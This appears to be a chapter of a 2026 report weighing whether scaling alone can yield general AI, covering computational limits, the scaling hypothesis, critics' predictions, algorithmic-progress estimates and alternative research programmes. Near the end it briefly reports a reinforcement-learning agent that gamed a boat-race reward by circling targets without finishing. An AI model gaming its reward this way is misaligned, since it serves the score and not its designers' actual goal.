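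Some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however much computation is available. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, three for research and design and seven for trials. A machine that did the research and design instantly would cut the total to seven years, making development only about 1.4 times as fast. The need to wait for experiments is the strongest part of Kelly's complaint about "thinkism".

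However, thinking can reduce the number of experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a machine that could pick out the successful ones in advance would allow the same number of trials to produce up to ten times as many new drugs. It might also shorten trials by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts survival. But nobody can know beforehand how much of the necessary information is already in the data.

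### Which kinds of "no limit" survive

In its strongest sense, "no limit" means that enough data and compute would solve every problem. This is false, because no program can solve the halting problem. Genewein and colleagues agree that even a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. The weakest sense, that nobody knows of any limit, is also false, at least for well-defined tasks such as checking programs or multiplying matrices.

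Unbounded improvement is harder to rule out. A better machine can determine whether more programs halt, find shorter tours and prove more theorems, and none of the results above implies that such progress must stop. They do imply that some of it will come to require enormous amounts of computation. In the dinner problem, each extra guest doubles the work of trying every list, so exponential growth in computation increases the number of guests it can handle only linearly. Altman describes the same relationship for intelligence, but the dinner problem is not evidence that intelligence in general follows it.

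None of these results places a ceiling at human level. They follow from the structure of the problems or from the kind of data available, so they apply to people as much as to machines. Most of the limits are also far above what people can do. In the dinner problem, one person can try every list for 16 guests in a day, an ordinary computer can do it for 46, and all the computers on the planet, near their physical limits, could do it for 127 in a year. The human brain evolved for finding food and getting along with other people, so its abilities are very unlikely to match the limits of mathematics.

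## Whether scaling alone can produce general intelligence

According to the scaling hypothesis, present methods will reach general intelligence if given enough data and compute. No theorem rules this out, since the proven limits apply to people as well as machines. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis often disagree about what it would mean for scaling to succeed "alone".

Some people use "scaling alone" to mean fixed-recipe scaling, in which developers change only the number of parameters, the data and the compute of today's models. Others mean refined scaling, in which developers keep the general approach (a large network that learns from human data and then practises on tasks) but keep improving its parts. The loosest version, large-scale learning, requires only that some learning system, perhaps one very unlike today's, would become generally intelligent if trained with enough compute.

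Whether OpenAI's o1 counts as a success for scaling depends on what "scaling" means. Anyone who expected a bigger pretrained model to acquire the same abilities without further invention would be disappointed that OpenAI had to add reinforcement learning and long reasoning. But both additions are further ways to use compute, so someone who believes in refined scaling could count o1 as a success.

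The same ambiguity appeared in 2022, when DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) quotes the Gato developers' claim that scaling "data, compute and parameters" could produce an agent able to do a large number of tasks and learn more with little extra data. One of the developers, Nando de Freitas, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that everything now depended on scale. But his list of remaining work included smarter memory and innovative data, which would take years of research.

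Nobody has properly tested scaling with a fixed method, because developers usually change their methods as they spend more. GPT-4.5 came fairly close to such a test, since it was a larger pretrained model that did not reason at length. It scored higher than GPT-4o but lower than o3 on the Epoch index, so scale helped, but the change of method helped more.

The doubters also differ in what they expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates whether scaling will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will ever amount to general intelligence. Continued progress is strong evidence against the view that the gains will stop, but much weaker evidence against the view that they will never amount to general intelligence.

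### Gwern's argument for scaling

The best-known defence of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published soon after the release of GPT-3. GPT-3 differed little from GPT-2 except in scale, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gwern took this as support for an old and radical theory that intelligence consists of simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

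Gwern suggests that a large network may work like many smaller ones whose answers average out, which favours simple explanations. On this account, a network trained on a few easy examples can do well by memorising and using superficial patterns. Harder and more varied data make those shortcuts fail, until the easiest way to predict well is to model what the data describe. For example, a model trained on fifty recipes can do well enough with stock phrases such as "bake until golden", but one trained on fifty million does better by keeping track of which ingredients are already in the bowl.

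He also thinks that training on many tasks makes a network better at learning new ones, so that it needs fewer examples. This is the most important part of the argument, because it means too little scale could explain poor sample efficiency, without any separate defect. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give this idea some support, since the model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But Astra's developers had changed a lot besides its size, so the result supports refined scaling more than the fixed recipe.

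In Gwern's strong version of the scaling hypothesis, once someone finds an architecture that scales well, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as networks grow. In his weak version, researchers would still have to discover the right algorithms and assemble an intelligent system module by module.

Most leaders of today's AI laboratories take a middle position on whether scaling alone is enough. Dario Amodei lists data quality and the choice of training objective among the things that matter, and Jared Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. Neither says that developers could stop inventing new methods.

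*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the strong claim that general intelligence is latent in the statistical regularities of large and varied datasets and that a large enough model will extract it. It argues that scale only turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence", because the finished system has a fixed structure and depends on settings that people chose. The objection would be stronger with a test that distinguished broader narrow intelligence from general intelligence, since it would be strange to call a system narrow if it handled every task people can think of. Human brains also depend on settings, which evolution supplied.

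### The critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been the most persistent critic. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (Marcus, 2025) restates his main objection, that these systems would never be reliable enough. He expected that even with more data they would have trouble with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and hallucinations (false statements presented as true).

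Reliability matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't detect its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. So Marcus is right that a small rate of error can make an impressive system useless for some purposes. But a modest improvement in reliability can also suddenly make it useful, and a system that checks its own work does better than these figures.

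In their June 2024 essay *AI Scaling Myths*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued in the introduction, as quoted in New Savanna's *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), that people had misunderstood what the research on predictability showed, that developers were already near the limit of high-quality data, and that there was strong pressure to make models smaller.

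Skeptics of scaling are right that it doesn't predictably produce new abilities, since scaling laws forecast a model's loss and not what it will be able to do. Their concern that training data will run out is also reasonable, although rewriting existing text, repeating it, and training on tasks with checkable answers have relieved the shortage for longer than many people expected. The pressure to make models smaller is weaker evidence against scaling, because training a small model on far more data than usual for its size is also a form of scaling.

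### Sutskever, Hassabis and the surveys

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among the earliest and most influential believers in scale. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes his later view that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In the same interview, with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. Sutskever now runs a research company with much less compute than OpenAI, so he has an interest in ideas mattering more than scale, while the leaders of the largest companies have the opposite interest.

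Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, thinks that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but he sees about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Even his more optimistic scenario therefore involves improving existing techniques as well as scaling them.

Genewein and colleagues, researchers at his own company, sound more definite. They describe the current approach as pretraining on human data, then several stages of further training, resulting in a model with frozen parameters that can reason at length and use tools. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for human-level AGI. They list several things it lacks, including much longer working memory, learning that continues after release, and robust decisions in interactive environments.

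They think most of these would be evolutions of the current approach, and that some will be necessary. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, which they expect researchers to turn to if the evolutions stop producing gains. So the consensus they describe rejects the idea that scaling a fixed recipe is enough, but leaves open whether scaling a refined one could be. The recipe has already changed a good deal, and they report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

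In the most quoted survey, published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent said "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

That is a large majority, but it is hard to know what they were rejecting, because a respondent who thought language models were a dead end could give the same answer as one who thought they needed a better memory. Most respondents also had no access to the leading companies' unreleased models, and all answered before the mathematical results of 2026. Genewein and colleagues report a more recent consensus, but it is their impression of the field rather than a count.

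### How the predictions turned out

The unfinished LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, from the GPT-3 era, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Their text would look more like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weak at it and achieve little with it. This prediction was wrong about language models in general, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But those systems had also learned to reason by reinforcement learning, so the prediction might still have been right about language models that only became larger.

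Deep learning did not hit the wall that Marcus described in 2022 either. GPT-4 came out a year after his essay, and models have improved on nearly every test since then. His list of weaknesses has proved more accurate than his headline. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, attributes the gains of a new Google model partly to fewer hallucinations. Hallucination was evidently still a problem by then, but a smaller one than before.

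In May 2022 Marcus also named five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. They included working as a competent cook in any kitchen, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and translating any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about proofs looks doubtful, since Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by AI, many of them in the proof language Lean. They also mention an AI system that converted a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, though this was easier than Marcus's coding task in one respect, because the system had a working original to copy. The cooking prediction remains open, with three years left.

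The claim that progress had stalled became popular in November 2024. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, 2024) reports that until a month before it was written, most of the industry had believed models would keep growing for the foreseeable future. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported, one after another, that leading developers were having trouble with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought it premature to declare model scaling dead, and they took the sudden change of mind as a reason to distrust the industry's forecasts in general.

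They were right to be cautious. The reports identified a real problem, as the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But reasoning models were meanwhile raising scores on the Epoch index faster than before. When Marcus declared "Scale Is All You Need" dead in December 2025, he could cite prominent researchers who no longer believed in it. Within a few months, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly.

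The scaling law relates loss to compute, not time, so a stall over time does not mean the law has failed. If a company fails to increase its compute effectively for two years, the law predicts little improvement from scale during that period. Looking back in about 2022, Gwern wrote in *scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent", and OpenAI's flat period does not contradict that. However, the remark does not establish that the curves lead to general intelligence.

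Optimists have missed deadlines too. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years at most. Both dates have passed. Machines surpass everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but METR still finds that they do worse than ordinary professionals at some tasks requiring judgement. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which was too early for the industry as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes.

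Google's recent experience shows how misleading a few bad months can be. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described a crisis at DeepMind in August 2026. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on its intelligence index.

Sceptics have generally been wrong more often than optimists about what models would be able to do, but optimists have been wrong about when. Neither record is a good guide to the progress still needed for general intelligence, because no one has yet reached it and found out which of the remaining problems were hard.

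### How much comes from scale and how much from method

If better methods account for most of the progress, scaling "alone" looks doubtful. But methods and scale turn out to be difficult to separate.

An influential estimate holds that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes together, including a new architecture, gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying the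 individual effects. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

They found that most of the missing efficiency came from the change of architecture. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage over the LSTM grows too.

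Suppose that the gap between the loss and its floor is $aC^{-p}$ for an old method and $bC^{-q}$ for a new one, where $C$ is compute. The new method matches the old one with a smaller amount of compute, $C'$, for which $bC'^{-q} = aC^{-p}$. The saving is therefore

$$\frac{C}{C'} = k\,C^{\,1-p/q}$$

where $k$ is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. But if $p$ were 0.06 and $q$ were 0.08, the saving would grow as $C^{0.25}$, which is tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

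Extrapolating from their own models to a typical budget of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these savings:

| Change of method | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| The other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

By this estimate, an LSTM trained with the whole budget would do no better than a 2023 model trained with about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply.

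The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in an exponent would change the total a lot. Genewein and colleagues also take the opposite view, that efficiency gains come mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Small changes might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000, but even if they explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72 per cent of the total.

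These results count against scaling a fixed method, since anyone who had kept enlarging LSTMs would have wasted nearly all their compute. They also count against the idea that better algorithms can replace scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. A researcher with a small computer might not have noticed how good the transformer was.

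Algorithmic progress may slow down if compute stops growing. The usual calculation of effective compute multiplies the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms as though they were independent, but Gundlach and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that they are. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. For example, a popular design called a mixture of experts runs only part of the network for each token. The advantage of ever larger models of this kind grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

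How much algorithmic improvements depend on scale matters a great deal to people who expect AI systems to improve their own algorithms very rapidly while the supply of chips stays almost fixed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that improvements that help only at large scale make such a software intelligence explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small.

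In his invented example, a company trains one model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. To exclude the effect of extra compute, the company should test the 2026 methods with $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the resulting model, the real gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Most of the apparent gain remains because compute only tripled between 2025 and 2026.

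Davidson's argument is sensible, but it relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Even the small yearly gap in his example would compound to a factor of about 18 if it lasted ten years.

The companies give different explanations of their recent gains. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 30 for Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class and 41 for its best recent Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it overall. Decrypt reports that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This fits an engineer's comment to Fortune in August that Google usually responds to a failing project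 by reorganising and reallocating compute. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced new roles for Hassabis and his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu that month.

Kavukcuoglu, who now leads DeepMind, gave more credit to method in November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. He did not claim that the process runs without people. His account may be compatible with the safety report, since three more Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, but the two differ in emphasis, and a safety report has a different purpose from a newspaper interview.

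### What may be missing, and who is building it

Critics and developers largely agree about the weaknesses of present models. They disagree about whether ordinary refinement will remove them.

**Continual learning.** A new employee gets better at the job every week, but a language model's parameters stay the same after training. If developers simply continue training it on new material, it may lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model can instead keep notes, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, or process a longer text. In a standard transformer, however, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens. Genewein and colleagues describe newer designs in which computation grows only in proportion to length, and systems that retrieve information from an external store. These may be good enough, though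 looking up a note about how to negotiate isn't quite the same as getting better at negotiating.

**Sample efficiency.** Florida requires learner drivers to spend 50 supervised hours at the wheel, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of simulated miles. This gap is large even considering that a teenage learner has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and that companies expect more of a driverless taxi than a pass in a driving test.

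To plan robustly, a system has to predict what its actions will lead to, so it needs some model of the world. Researchers found in 2022 that a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board. In a later study, a model learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but the map implied by its answers was full of impossible streets. That map was good enough for the usual routes, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the real streets and the model had to find detours, its accuracy dropped to 67 per cent.

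Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks scaling language models will never lead to human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build world models, which learn from video and other observations how the world changes. He objects to making a system predict every detail. No one can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a system that tries will waste much of its capacity.

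His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary. An encoder $E$ turns each piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor $g$ tries to work out the numbers for a missing piece $y$ from those for a visible piece $x$. Training reduces the distance between the two:

$$\lVert g(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert$$

The encoder can leave out the leaves. It could also reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful, by giving every video the same numbers, so researchers have to add safeguards against this. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before, after the system had been trained on about 62 hours of robot video. But the system had first been trained on more than a million hours of internet video, which would take a person 114 years to watch. LeCun's method may use data better, but it still needs a lot of data.

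The chief executive of Odyssey, another company in the field, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. A leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 will require much more data, and suitable video is harder to find than text. Some companies pay people to wear cameras on their heads while they cook and do the laundry.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, wants to stop using human data altogether. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience. Such systems need not be limited to what people know. AlphaZero is the best evidence for this idea, but it played 44 million games of chess against itself, generated on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

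Outside games, Silver's approach also needs a reward that matches what its designers want. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The system learned to score well by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. Most useful work has no score, and people who learn by trial and error usually begin with some idea of what they are trying to achieve.

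Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in older AI programs. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, raised $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic AI company. He compares a language model to a net that will always have holes, even though more data and parameters can make it denser. He proposes joining the model to a structured collection of concepts that can change after training.

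In one demonstration, the company's system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and her editor, who had no expertise in the subject, then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. Scientists had also published on such structures for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the extra machinery was necessary.

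A weaker form of the neurosymbolic idea has already succeeded. When a language model writes a program to test a guess, or submits a proof to Lean, a neural network makes suggestions and a system of exact rules checks them. Marcus has argued that recent models' use of code vindicates him, and Kaplan or Amodei could describe the same models as a triumph of scale. Both descriptions are accurate, because refined scaling includes adding tools.

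Neurosymbolic work can be cheap to start, as Unreasonable's budget shows, but Cao's design still contains a language model that was expensive to train. World models and learning from experience also need a lot of computation. If LeCun or Silver succeeds, refined scaling will not be the only way to general intelligence, but the looser claim about large-scale learning will look stronger. The largest companies are hedging. Google DeepMind is building world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. A successor to the transformer could therefore easily come from a company that already has some of the biggest computers.
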